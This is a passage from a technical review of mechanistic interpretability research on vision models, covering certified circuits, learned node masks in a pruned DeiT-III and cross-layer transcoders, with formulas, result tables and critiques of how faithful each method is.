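The final circuit contains only certified components. The 1,000 runs give only an estimate of the probability that a component appears in a run, so certification requires a statistical test of whether the true probability is above $\tau$. The test also corrects for the number of components considered. With $\tau = 0.95$ and 3,840 components, a component has to appear in about 98% of the runs to be certified.

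Statisticians have long used similar voting to choose variables for their models. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's method, from *Stability Selection* (2008), puts an upper limit on the expected number of wrongly selected variables, which *Variable selection with error control* (2011) describes as one of the method's main attractions. Anani and colleagues' guarantee instead limits how much the selection can change, not how many of the selected components are wrong. They took the rule for abstaining on one component at a time from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), which certifies the label of each pixel in an image. If all the pixels had to pass together, a single unstable one could prevent any certificate.

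### What the theorem guarantees

If the procedure certifies a component, then changing up to $r$ of the example images cannot reverse the majority vote on it. A change can be an insertion, a deletion or a substitution. This number is known as the certified radius, and two of the settings determine it:

$$r = \Big\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \Big\rfloor,$$

where $\tau$ is the confidence threshold, $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each image, and the brackets mean rounding down. (ACDC's pruning threshold has the same symbol but is a different quantity.) In the experiments, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

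The formula comes from *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), which aims to protect malware detectors from attackers who edit a few bytes of a program. Random deletion alone covers all three kinds of change. If someone replaces $r$ of the zebra photographs, random deletion removes every affected photograph with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and the extraction method then receives the same images as it would have without the change. The change can therefore lower a component's probability of selection by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A probability above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ is at least $1.5-\tau$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

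With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the ratio of the logarithms is 5.67, so $r$ is 5. Changing five photographs can lower a probability of 0.95 by at most 0.41, to 0.54, which is still a majority. Changing six could lower it to 0.48.

However, a probability of 0.54 is below $\tau$, so a new run of the whole procedure on the changed photographs would abstain on that component and leave it out. In its lay summary, *Certified Circuits* describes the guarantee as meaning that the selected circuit will not change. The proof shows only that a certified component cannot become one that most runs exclude, though it can still lose its certificate.

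A larger radius also requires more images. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, each run keeps only about five of 50 images, which may be too few for the extraction method to work well. Anani and colleagues therefore used $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ in their main image experiments, which keeps about 20 images but guarantees stability against only one change. When they tried larger radii with 50 images and a base method that kept 60% of the components, accuracy fell sharply once $r$ exceeded about 3. With 500 images, accuracy was stable up to $r = 11$, and with 1,000 images, certified circuits still beat ordinary ones at $r = 59$.

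Even these radii are too small to cover the variation between Vi-CD's runs, because any two of its 128-photograph samples differ in about 115 photographs. With $\tau = 0.95$, a radius of 115 would require a deletion probability of 0.995, which would leave fewer than one photograph on average.

### How abstention changes the size of a circuit

The base method in the image experiments scores every component and keeps the same top share of each layer. Suppose it keeps five of the ten components in a layer. For zebra, four components appear in every run, and the fifth is one of two others, each of which appears in about half the runs. The procedure certifies the first four and abstains on the other two. For church, only two components appear in every run, and the remaining three are drawn from six others. The certified circuit therefore has four components for zebra and two for church, even though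 the settings are the same.

Circuit size can therefore vary by class without Vi-CD's hand-set thresholds. But the user still has to choose the example images, the extraction method, the share of components it keeps before the vote, $\tau$, $p_{\text{del}}$, the number of runs and the accepted risk of a wrong certificate. If the base method kept eight components instead of five, the certified circuits would probably be larger too. Anani and colleagues tried a range of shares and reported the one with the highest average accuracy on each test set. Someone with only ordinary ImageNet photographs could not choose the best circuit size for blurred photographs this way.

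Abstention can also remove something the model needs. In the earlier example, either head P or head Q alone could supply the whole zebra signal. If an extraction method keeps P in half the runs and Q in the other half, the procedure abstains on both, and the resulting circuit cannot recognise zebras. Methods that score each component separately are less likely to have this problem, since they would give P and Q similar scores. Searches such as Vi-CD are more prone to it because they keep only one of two interchangeable connections.

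### Results on ResNets

Most of the image experiments used ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, convolutional networks whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, as a transformer's do. The components were the 3,840 channels at the ends of four groups of blocks. Anani and colleagues ranked them by three scores:

- Relevance estimates how much each channel contributes to the output, averaged over the images.
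- Activation is the average strength of the channel's response.
- Rank orders the channels by activation for each image and then combines the orders.

The researchers extracted circuits for 100 random ImageNet classes, using 50 validation images per class, and set all channels outside each circuit to zero. Accuracy is the share of target-class images that the circuit labels correctly. They tested the circuits on the same ImageNet images used for extraction and on four sets of unfamiliar images. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard for classifiers, OOD-CV shows objects in new settings, poses and weather, the ImageNet-C images are out of focus, and ImageNet-O shows objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes.

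These are the best results for ResNet-101 with the relevance score:

| Test images | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Share kept, ordinary | Share kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
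| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

The reported gains on unfamiliar images are up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 41% fewer neurons, but these relative figures come from different test sets. The 56% gain is on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 60% to 94% and the circuit was 15% smaller. The 41% reduction is on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-O, where accuracy rose by 28% and 6% respectively.

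Typical gains were smaller, with a median improvement of 5 percentage points (8% in relative terms) and a median size reduction of 29% over all three scores and five test sets. The rank score gained no more than 4 points on any test set. Its results also changed a great deal between versions of the paper. In the February 2026 preprint, certification raised its ImageNet accuracy from 47% to 83%, a relative gain of 76%. In the later version, the ordinary circuit already reached 81% and the gain was 2%.

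Averaging over many runs explains part of the improvement, but the stricter threshold also helps. Anani and colleagues built circuits from every channel that appeared in more than half of the same 1,000 runs. These did better than ordinary circuits but clearly worse than certified ones on all five test sets. The researchers believe the stricter threshold helps by removing misleading channels. Another possible reason is that it lets the share of channels kept differ between layers, while the ordinary method keeps the same share in each. Running the ordinary method with the same number of channels in each layer as the certified circuit would separate the two explanations.

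### Higher accuracy than the full model

On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits are right 94% of the time, compared with 7% for the full model. A circuit that faithfully reproduced the model would also make its mistakes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built this test set from photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassified and estimated human accuracy on it at about 90%. Removing two thirds of a ResNet's channels is unlikely to make it better than people at recognising these objects.

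A bias towards the target class is a more likely explanation. The extraction favours channels that support "zebra" and removes many that support other classes, and the test then uses only zebra images. As in Vi-CD's test, a circuit that predicted "zebra" for every image would get a perfect score.

The preprint's test on pictures of other classes cannot rule this out. The full ResNet-101 classified 83% of those pictures correctly, compared with 67% for ordinary relevance circuits and 1% for certified ones. Anani and colleagues interpret the low score as a sign that the certified circuits are specific to their class. But a zebra circuit that labels every picture a zebra would also score 0% on this test. The circuits' false-alarm rates would settle the question.

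The ImageNet-O scores are even harder to interpret, because none of the dataset's pictures belongs to any of the 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues selected pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. If Anani and colleagues counted that class as correct, a score of 98% means that the circuits nearly always give the same wrong answer as the ResNet-50.

### Results on a vision transformer

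The accuracy gains almost disappeared in a supervised ViT-B/16. With the relevance score, the best accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 percentage points on any test set. Certified circuits again improved most on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV, where they gained about 2 points and were considerably smaller. Certification therefore looks more useful for shrinking ViT circuits than for making them more accurate.

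The test differed somewhat between the two architectures, however. The ViT had 9,216 components, which were the 768 numbers that each of its 12 MLP blocks adds to the residual stream. Setting one of them to zero removes that block's contribution, but the residual stream still carries everything that the attention heads and other blocks have added. Setting a ResNet channel to zero at the end of a group of blocks removes all the information in that channel. The ViT circuits therefore include every attention head, however few MLP outputs they keep, which may leave less for certification to improve.

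The procedure can also certify edges. Anani and colleagues combined it with EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small, where the certified circuits were at least as accurate as ordinary ones. Using Vi-CD as the base method would take much more computation. For ResNet-101, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1 second for a single run, because the researchers scored each image once and reused the scores. In Vi-CD, each decision depends on earlier removals, so every subset needs a new search. With 128 photographs and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, 1,000 searches would require running more than 100 million images through the model for one class.

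### Stable components can still be wrong

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that an explanation that never changes would satisfy many definitions of stability while being uninformative. The magnitude score that Hamblin and colleagues used as a baseline is close to such an explanation because it ignores the images. Deleting some of them would never change the circuit, so every kernel would get a certificate, even though the score did worse than the other three scores.

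A certified component can also respond to a shortcut, a clue that often appears with the object but is not part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associate hummingbirds with feeders, shovels with snow and garbage trucks with dumpsters. If 30 of 50 hummingbird photographs include a feeder, a random subset of 20 will include about 12 with feeders. A channel that detects feeders could then appear in nearly every run and be certified.

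Anani and colleagues argue that abstention removes features that do not belong to the class, and show examples of such channels. Abstention plausibly removes clues that appear in only a few photographs, but it cannot be expected to remove a clue that most of the photographs share. The high accuracy on OOD-CV is some evidence that the circuits do not rely on familiar settings, but only six classes were available, and a bias towards the target class could produce the same result.

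The certificate also applies to only one extraction method with fixed settings. Méloux and colleagues changed two settings of EAP-IG on a language model completing a sentence with a later year. They used the median of the scores instead of the sum, and patching instead of mean ablation. The original and changed settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three, a Jaccard similarity of 0.086, although both reproduced the model's answers about equally well. Each circuit could in principle be stable under changes to the examples.

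Other researchers have developed guarantees for faithfulness itself. *Provable Guarantees for Automated Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses formal verification to find circuits that agree with the full model over a continuous range of inputs, but Anani and colleagues note that it has so far worked only on small networks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead calculates confidence intervals for how well a circuit matches the model under interventions, and applies this method to circuits in GPT-2 Small. The intervals depend on which interventions the researcher samples.

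## Learned masks for 100 ImageNet classes in DeiT-III

Anani and colleagues made circuits more stable by voting on the results of an existing extraction method. Zhang instead trained on/off switches for each of 74,160 nodes in a supervised vision transformer together, and repeated this for 100 ImageNet classes. In the November 2026 version of the study, which differs from the first version of March, the average circuit keeps 15.0% of the nodes. Zhang wanted to know whether deleting most of a model's weights makes its decisions simpler. The circuits did not get smaller after the deletion, but several reasonable changes to the extraction would have made them appear to shrink.

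The main model is DeiT-III, a ViT-Base-sized model that classifies 83.7% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Its training recipe, from *DeiT III* (2022), treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Zhang repeated the main comparisons for 20 classes in DeiT-B, an older supervised model of the same size.

### Training a switch for every node

The mask method comes from work on language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. They then learned masks that isolate the nodes needed for each of 20 simple tasks. One model needed only 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

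Earlier work had already used learned masks. Conmy and colleagues tested an older version on nodes and found it worse than ACDC. Bhaskar and colleagues then applied masks to edges, and their GPT-2 circuits had less than half as many edges as equally faithful circuits from earlier methods. Gao and colleagues returned to nodes because masking them takes less computation, and their circuits were much smaller than those found by keeping the nodes with the highest gradient scores.

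Zhang places nodes at the following points in each of DeiT-III's 12 blocks (a block is one layer of heads and its MLP block):

| Location | Nodes per block |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm output before attention | 768 |
| Queries, keys and values (one node per head for each) | 36 |
| Attention output | 768 |
| LayerNorm output before the MLP | 768 |
| MLP hidden units | 3,072 |
| MLP output | 768 |
| Total | 6,180 |

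Most nodes are single numbers in an activation vector, so this division is much finer than Vi-CD's graph of whole heads and MLP blocks. Each node $i$ has a mask value $m_i$ between −1 and 1. If $m_i$ is positive, the node keeps its value. Otherwise, the node takes its average value at that token position across the validation images. The same mask applies to every image and token, and the model's weights stay fixed.

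All the mask values start near 0.5, so every node is on. Training then runs the masked model on images of the class and an equal number of images of other classes, and adjusts the mask values to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{decision}) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(m_i), \qquad p(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_c}+e^{z_r}}.$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the class, $z_r$ is the highest logit among the other 999 classes, and $p(\text{no})$ is $1-p(\text{yes})$. The decision is "yes" if the full model assigns the image to the class and "no" otherwise. The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ rises smoothly from 0.27 at $m=-1$ to 0.73 at $m=1$. A tiny change in $m_i$ usually doesn't flip the on/off switch, so the switch has no useful gradient, and training uses the slope of this curve instead.

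Using only the strongest rival class keeps the loss consistent with the model's prediction. If the alligator logit is 5 and the other 999 are all 0, the model predicts alligator. But a loss that pooled the other classes would give them a combined logit of $\log 999 \approx 6.9$, which is higher than 5, and would count the answer as "no".

The second term is the size penalty, with $\lambda = 4\times10^{-5}$. Moving 1,000 nodes from fully on to fully off lowers the penalty by about 0.018, so a group of that size tends to stay in the circuit only if losing it would raise the first term by more than that.

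Unlike Vi-CD, this method penalises false alarms, because half of the training images show other classes. Mean ablation also lets the circuit include information that activation patching would miss. In one task that Gao and colleagues studied, both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the nodes that copy the name. In DeiT-III, a mask trained with mean ablation can keep nodes that detect water or mud if those nodes help the model recognise alligators, whereas Vi-CD is designed to leave out such background clues.

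### Trimming circuits to equal fidelity

Some models' decisions are easier to reproduce than others', so training with the same penalty can produce circuits that differ in both size and fidelity. Zhang therefore compares circuits only after trimming each to the same level of agreement with its full model. Zhang measures agreement on 50 validation images of the class and 50 of other classes.

The share of images on which the circuit and the model agree is a poor measure when the model rarely predicts the class. Zhang uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

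$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuit and the model made the same numbers of "yes" and "no" decisions independently. Consider circuits from two models, each tested on 100 images:

| | Model that often predicts the class | Model that rarely predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" decisions by the model | 50 | 20 |
| "Yes" decisions by the circuit | 50 | 20 |
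| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.69 |

For the second model, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69. A circuit that never predicted the class would agree with this model on 80% of the images but have a κ of zero.

For each class, the target is the lowest κ that any model's trained circuit reaches. Zhang ranks the nodes in every circuit by mask value, tries 37 sizes between 10% and 100% of the trained circuit, and keeps the smallest that meets the target. For American alligator in the unpruned DeiT-III, this removed the 700 or so nodes with the lowest mask values, reducing the circuit from 16.7% of the model's nodes (about 12,400) to 15.8% (about 11,700).

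The matched κ averages 0.69, which corresponds to about 85% agreement on a test where the full model makes equal numbers of "yes" and "no" decisions. These circuits therefore roughly reproduce the model's decisions, and a closer match would need a different selection of nodes or more of them.

### Circuits before and after weight pruning

Zhang compared the unpruned DeiT-III with versions that had lost 70% or 90% of their weights, through either magnitude pruning or Wanda. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers the typical size of each weight's input, so it can keep a small weight if its input is usually large. The pruned models were then trained for two more epochs, either on the ImageNet labels or to imitate the unpruned model's output probabilities (distillation).

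| Model | Circuit size, % of nodes | Difference from dense, in points (95% interval) | Classes with a smaller circuit than in the dense model | Nodes in at least 90% of class circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0 | | | 2.66% |
| Wanda 70%, distilled | 15.6 | +0.57 (0.37 to 0.78) | 30 of 100 | 2.82% |
| Wanda 70%, labels | 15.8 | +0.75 (0.50 to 1.00) | 31 of 100 | 2.90% |
| Wanda 90%, distilled | 15.9 | +0.84 (0.36 to 1.31) | 35 of 100 | 3.11% |
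| Wanda 90%, labels | 15.8 | +0.72 (0.23 to 1.19) | 32 of 100 | 3.11% |

Extra training on labels without pruning also enlarged the circuits slightly, by 0.24 points. Magnitude pruning to 70% enlarged them the most, by 2.12 points. In DeiT-B, the average circuit also grew in every pruned model, but with only 20 classes, some of the differences could be due to chance.

Measured by weights rather than nodes, a dense circuit makes up 22.8% of the model. In the models recovered on labels, the circuits make up a similar share of the surviving weights, 24.2% after 70% pruning and 24.9% after 90% pruning. They have about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense circuits, respectively, but only because pruning removed weights throughout the model.

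Part of the growth in nodes may reflect fragility, because a model that tolerates ablation less well may need a larger circuit. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the nodes with their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned models about half and the 90%-pruned models almost none. But magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits more than Wanda did, even though the two 70%-pruned models recovered on labels were equally fragile. When the replacements were activations from images of other classes instead of averages, the 70% Wanda model's circuits were still larger, by 1.09 points, but the difference for the 90% model fell to 0.18 points and could be zero. So the evidence that pruning doesn't shrink class circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them.

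Gao and colleagues found the opposite in language models trained with sparse weights from the start. At any accuracy target, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of comparable dense models. They measured size by counting nonzero weights, so some of the difference could arise because the sparse models have fewer of them everywhere. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counted nodes instead and found smaller circuits in sparse models than in a dense one on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third.

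Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a model's computation around the few available weights, whereas pruning after training removes weights from a computation that is already organised. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) fits this explanation, since many of the surviving weights in sparsely trained language models have understandable roles on their own. Training a vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch would test the explanation directly.

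### What the class circuits share

About 1,970 nodes, or 2.66%, belong to at least 90 of the dense model's 100 class circuits. If each circuit kept as many nodes at each location as it does now but chose them at random, only 0.19% of nodes would be shared that widely, probably at locations where most circuits keep nearly every node. The shared core is 17.7% the size of an average circuit, so more than four fifths of a typical circuit lies outside it.

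Many of the other nodes are shared too, since the average node is in 15 of the 100 circuits. Related classes have only slightly more similar circuits than unrelated ones. Zhang sorted the classes into 13 groups, such as birds, vehicles and food, and found that the Jaccard similarity was 0.023 higher within groups than between them (95% interval 0.013 to 0.033). Żukowska and colleagues saw a clearer pattern in OpenCLIP, but they compared much more closely related classes, such as two breeds of corgi. The weaker pattern in DeiT-III is therefore not evidence that supervised training makes related classes share less.

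Pruning also tends to reduce accuracy more for classes with larger circuits. The rank correlation between the size of the dense circuit and the accuracy lost at 90% pruning is roughly 0.4 to 0.5. This may be because classes with large circuits are harder to recognise, since circuit size correlates strongly with the model's confidence and margin. Some association remained after Zhang controlled for six such factors, but for classes left out of the fitting, circuit size clearly improved predictions only for magnitude pruning.

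### Restoring the pruned weights

A circuit can reproduce the model's decisions under mean ablation without containing the parts that the model normally relies on. Zhang tested the dense circuits with a different intervention:

1. Prune the dense model to 70% in one step, with no training afterwards.
2. Measure the damage to each class, defined as the drop in the average log-probability of the correct answer.
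3. Find the pruned weights that connect two nodes in the class's dense circuit.
4. Return those weights to their original values and measure how much of the damage disappears.

Restoring each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, summed over the 100 classes. This meant restoring only 3.6% and 4.1%, respectively, of the weights in the blocks' linear layers. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42% of the damage, as did restoring weights outside the circuit that had similar pruning scores.

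The American alligator class lost the most accuracy, falling from 92% to 48% after pruning. Restoring the weights in its own circuit returned accuracy to 92% and reversed 79% of the drop in log-probability, compared with 28% for the circuits of other classes.

The control with similar pruning scores sometimes had too few weights to choose from. In a stricter version, Zhang restored the same number of weights inside and outside the circuit for every layer and range of pruning scores. Restoring weights in the class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage from Wanda pruning, compared with 8% for the control. In DeiT-B, the figures were 79% and 13%.

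Zhang also tried choosing weights for a class without finding a circuit, using five scores based on training images of the class. The best score undid 65% of the damage from Wanda pruning and 66% of the damage from magnitude pruning, while circuits with the same number of weights undid 95% and 82%. Two of the scores, which used gradients from the pruned model, mostly pushed the model towards assigning every image to the target class. They raised the share of other classes' images assigned to that class by 60 to 88 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for the circuits.

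The restoration test is better evidence of relevance than agreement under ablation alone. The circuits were learned without any information about pruning, and the test leaves the rest of the pruned model running instead of replacing it with averages. The controls show that the result is largely specific to the class and does not come merely from restoring weights that look important. The test does not establish that every node in the circuit is necessary, since a smaller set of the same weights might repair nearly as much. Zhang tried it only on dense circuits at 70% pruning.

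### Five choices that change the comparison

Zhang found five extraction settings that can change an apparent difference between dense and pruned models. Some of these effects are larger than any difference pruning produced in the main experiment.

| Setting | Alternative | Result with the alternative | Result with the main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image order | All images of the class first | Distilled 90% model's circuits 6.1 points larger than dense | 1.46 points larger with shuffled images |
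| Objective | Classify all 1,000 classes | Shared core grows from 11.9% to 25.0% of nodes at 90% pruning | Grows from 2.66% to 3.11% |
| Target | ImageNet labels | Circuits can follow a rule the model lacks | Training rewards only the model's own decisions |
| LayerNorm | No limit on rescaling | Distilled 90% model's circuits 2.32 points smaller than dense | 0.29 points larger |
| Fidelity | Raw agreement | Distilled 90% model's circuits keep 14.2% of nodes | 15.9% with κ |

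The image-order and LayerNorm results come from 20 of the 100 classes, so the main-method figures differ from those for the full set.

Image order changed the dense model's circuits considerably. With all the images of the class first, the circuits kept 11.9% of the nodes and agreed with the model on 87.4% of the images. With shuffled images, the circuits kept 15.6% and agreed on 89.1%. The distilled 90% model's circuits hardly changed, so sorting the images widened the gap between the models. On six classes, the gap was 7.8 points with sorted images and 7.3 after changing the random starting values of the masks, but only 2.1 and 2.3 with two different shuffled orders. The effect therefore comes from sorting, not random variation between runs.

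The objective mainly affects the shared core. If an alligator circuit must classify all 1,000 classes, it also needs the parts that recognise pizzas and violins. Those parts then recur in nearly every class's circuit and appear to be general-purpose. Zhang changed the target, the averages and the treatment of LayerNorm along with the objective, so the table gives only an upper bound on the objective's effect.

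Raw agreement favours the 90%-pruned models because they predict the class less often. With that measure, the distilled model's circuits are on average 0.53 points smaller than the dense model's, but with κ they are 0.84 points larger. The interval for the first difference includes zero, so it does not show that pruning simplifies the circuits.

### How a circuit can follow a rule the model lacks

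Training a mask to match the labels favors circuits that correct the model's mistakes. The label-trained circuits of a 90%-pruned model separated their classes from the rest with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the full model. As with Anani and colleagues' certified circuits, the higher accuracy is a sign that the circuits are not faithful to the full model.

Zhang demonstrated the problem with a swap control, which trains a mask to assign images of one class to a different, unrelated one, for example by labelling pictures of pizza "alligator". The full model has no such rule, yet the masks produced the target class on 92.9% of new images, using 19.0% of the dense model's nodes. When the labels were random and there was no rule to find, accuracy was 52.5%, close to chance. The masks had therefore built a general rule out of parts that do something else in the full model, rather than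 memorising individual pictures.

Removing nodes can change which class has the highest logit. Suppose that on a picture of pizza, one group of nodes adds 6 to the pizza logit, another adds 1 to the alligator logit, and a third subtracts 2 from the alligator logit. With all three groups in place, pizza wins by 6 to −1. If only the second group remains, alligator wins by 1 to 0. With 74,160 switches, there are a vast number of such combinations that training could find.

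Drori found the same weakness in language models. In one task, the model completes a phrase with "he" or "she" to match a name, and about 10 nodes are enough. In a nonsense version, where the required answers were "is" for male names and "when" for female names, masks of only about 30 nodes gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy.

Training on the model's own decisions no longer rewards such rules, but a mask can still reach the right answers by a different method than the model uses. Drori gave a language model sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun matches the first. During mask training, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite the second name's. Of 100 runs, 77 reached the required performance. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave almost no probability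 to the correct pronoun, although the full model gave it 81% on average.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a related problem for four extraction methods on 14 language-model tasks. Of two circuits of the same size, the one with the higher faithfulness score can behave less like the original model on new inputs. Equal κ values therefore don't guarantee that two circuits work the same way. For DeiT-III, the restoration test makes it less likely that a circuit follows a route the full model doesn't use, because restoring weights in unrelated nodes would not normally repair the class so well. Testing the circuits on unusual photographs, such as alligators on snow, would show whether they also fail where the full model fails.

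In a comment on Drori's post, another researcher suggests a different safeguard. Training could ablate random subsets of what lies outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to cause as much harm as possible, instead of ablating all of it at once. A circuit could then no longer depend on one combination of removals that happens to work.

### Why LayerNorm needs a limit

LayerNorm can make a few nodes seem sufficient even when the full model uses many. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the alligator signal in the residual stream, and the vector's standard deviation is 10. LayerNorm divides by 10, which leaves a signal of 1. If a circuit keeps only two of the nodes, the raw signal falls to 2. But replacing the other nodes with averages also removes much of the variation in the vector. If the standard deviation falls to 2 as well, the signal after LayerNorm is still 1, the same as with all ten nodes.

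Drori tested this by making LayerNorm use the full model's scale, and the circuits needed far more nodes to reach the same performance. Zhang did the same to the label-trained circuits in DeiT-III. Their accuracy fell by 22.6 points in the dense model, 19.2 after 70% pruning and 11.3 after 90%. The dense model's circuits depended most on the rescaling, so without this control they look smaller than they need to be for a given fidelity.

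Using exactly the full model's scale during training causes another problem. The averages sometimes increase the variation at a token, and dividing by a much smaller original scale can then produce numbers too large for the computer to handle. Nine of the circuits in Zhang's test collapsed to zero nodes. The solution is to divide by

$$\max(s_{\text{clean}},\, s),$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the standard deviation in the full model on the same image and $s$ is the one in the circuit. In the example, this gives $2/10 = 0.2$ instead of 1. If ablation raised the standard deviation to 15, LayerNorm would divide by 15 as usual.

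The limit changes how pruned and dense circuits compare. When Zhang removed it from finished circuits, the average κ fell from 0.78 to 0.63 in the dense model but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in the distilled 90% model. The dense model then needed more nodes to reach the same agreement, so the pruned circuits seemed smaller without the limit, by 0.18 points at 70% and 2.32 points at 90%, although both intervals include zero.

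However, a circuit that takes its scale from a separate run of the full model is not a standalone subnetwork. Fixing the scale also doesn't remove every distortion. In one of Drori's models, it made the circuits generalise better to sentences with two names of the same gender, but in a smaller model it made them generalise worse.

### How far the sizes and nodes can be trusted

The 15.0% figure depends heavily on the size penalty. In a sample of 20 classes, dense circuits kept 20.6% of the nodes with half the usual penalty, 15.1% with the usual penalty and 7.5% with double. Pruned circuits were larger at all three settings.

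Trimming also leaves unnecessary nodes. In the dense model, circuits trained with double the penalty reached the same κ as trimmed circuits from the main method with 7.3 percentage points fewer nodes, because trimming only removes the lowest-ranked nodes, while new training can choose a different combination. With the penalty that gives each model its smallest circuits, the dense model needs only 9.2% of the nodes. The distilled 90% model needs 3.3 points more, and the 70% model needs 1.3 points more, though this last difference could be zero. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the size of any one model's circuits.

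The identity of the nodes is even less reliable. Two extractions with the same image order produced circuits of similar size but with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.65, which means that roughly a fifth of the nodes in an alligator circuit would be different after another extraction. Random circuits of this size would have a similarity of about 0.08, so most of the overlap is not due to chance.

Even repeating a run with identical settings changes about 3% of the on/off decisions, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. For circuits that keep 15.6% of the nodes, that alone would reduce the Jaccard similarity between runs to about 0.82. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* calls a task's circuits non-unique if two different ones both perform within a chosen tolerance of the full model. DeiT-III's class circuits probably meet this definition for any reasonable tolerance. Zhang therefore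 compares the circuits' sizes and overlap, but does not claim that a particular node belongs to a class.

Both models in the study are supervised, so the results do not show whether contrastive training produces larger or smaller class circuits. The same method could work on CLIP, but it would need to include the learned scale on CLIP's logits. Leaving out the scale could by itself make a circuit look very small. In the earlier example, the cosines for zebra and horse were 0.30 and 0.25. Without the scale, a correct decision with that margin lowers the two-way loss by only 0.025 compared with a coin toss, enough to offset Zhang's penalty on about 1,300 nodes. With a scale of 100, the loss falls by 0.69, which could offset the penalty on about 37,000 nodes.

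## Concept circuits in CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT

In September 2026, Chen, Li and Peng used a single method to compare models trained in three ways in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They found dense connections between the deep layers of CLIP, strong connections between the shallow and middle layers of DINO, and mostly connections between neighbouring layers in a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. They attribute these differences to the training methods, but the models also differ in other ways that could explain them.

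DINO learns from images without labels or captions, so it needs an added classifier to assign images to named classes. During training, two copies of a network receive different crops of the same image, and one learns to predict the other's output.

### Imitating the MLP blocks

The method depends on a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate a model's MLP blocks. It takes the input of a block, activates a small number of features and predicts the block's output from them. In an ordinary transcoder, a feature contributes only to the output of the block in its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, it can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks. If $x^\ell$ is the input to the MLP block in layer $\ell$, the feature activations $z^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat y^\ell$ are

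$$z^\ell = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}z^k.$$

The function $\phi$ sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each model on ImageNet photographs, with 6,144 features per layer and about 35 active at a time. Transcoders with more features, or more active at once, imitated the model better, but their features were harder to interpret. The researchers call the features concepts and interpret each one from the images that activate it most. On a photograph of a school bus, the active concepts in CLIP progressed from colours and grids to wheels and windows, then to whole vehicles.

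### From weights to a class subgraph

Once a transcoder is trained, its weights no longer depend on the image. Chen and colleagues use them to calculate how strongly any feature $s$ affects a later feature $t$:

$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell\in L_{st}} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle.$$

The sum includes everything $s$ writes to the layers between the two features, and the inner product measures how much of it $t$ responds to. This covers only the direct route through the residual stream. The transcoder has no features for attention heads and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, reflects them only indirectly.

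With thousands of features in a space of 768 dimensions, many vectors overlap by accident, so two features can have a large weight between them and almost never be active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1(a_s>0)\,\mathbf 1(a_t>0)\big]\,w_{s\to t}.$$

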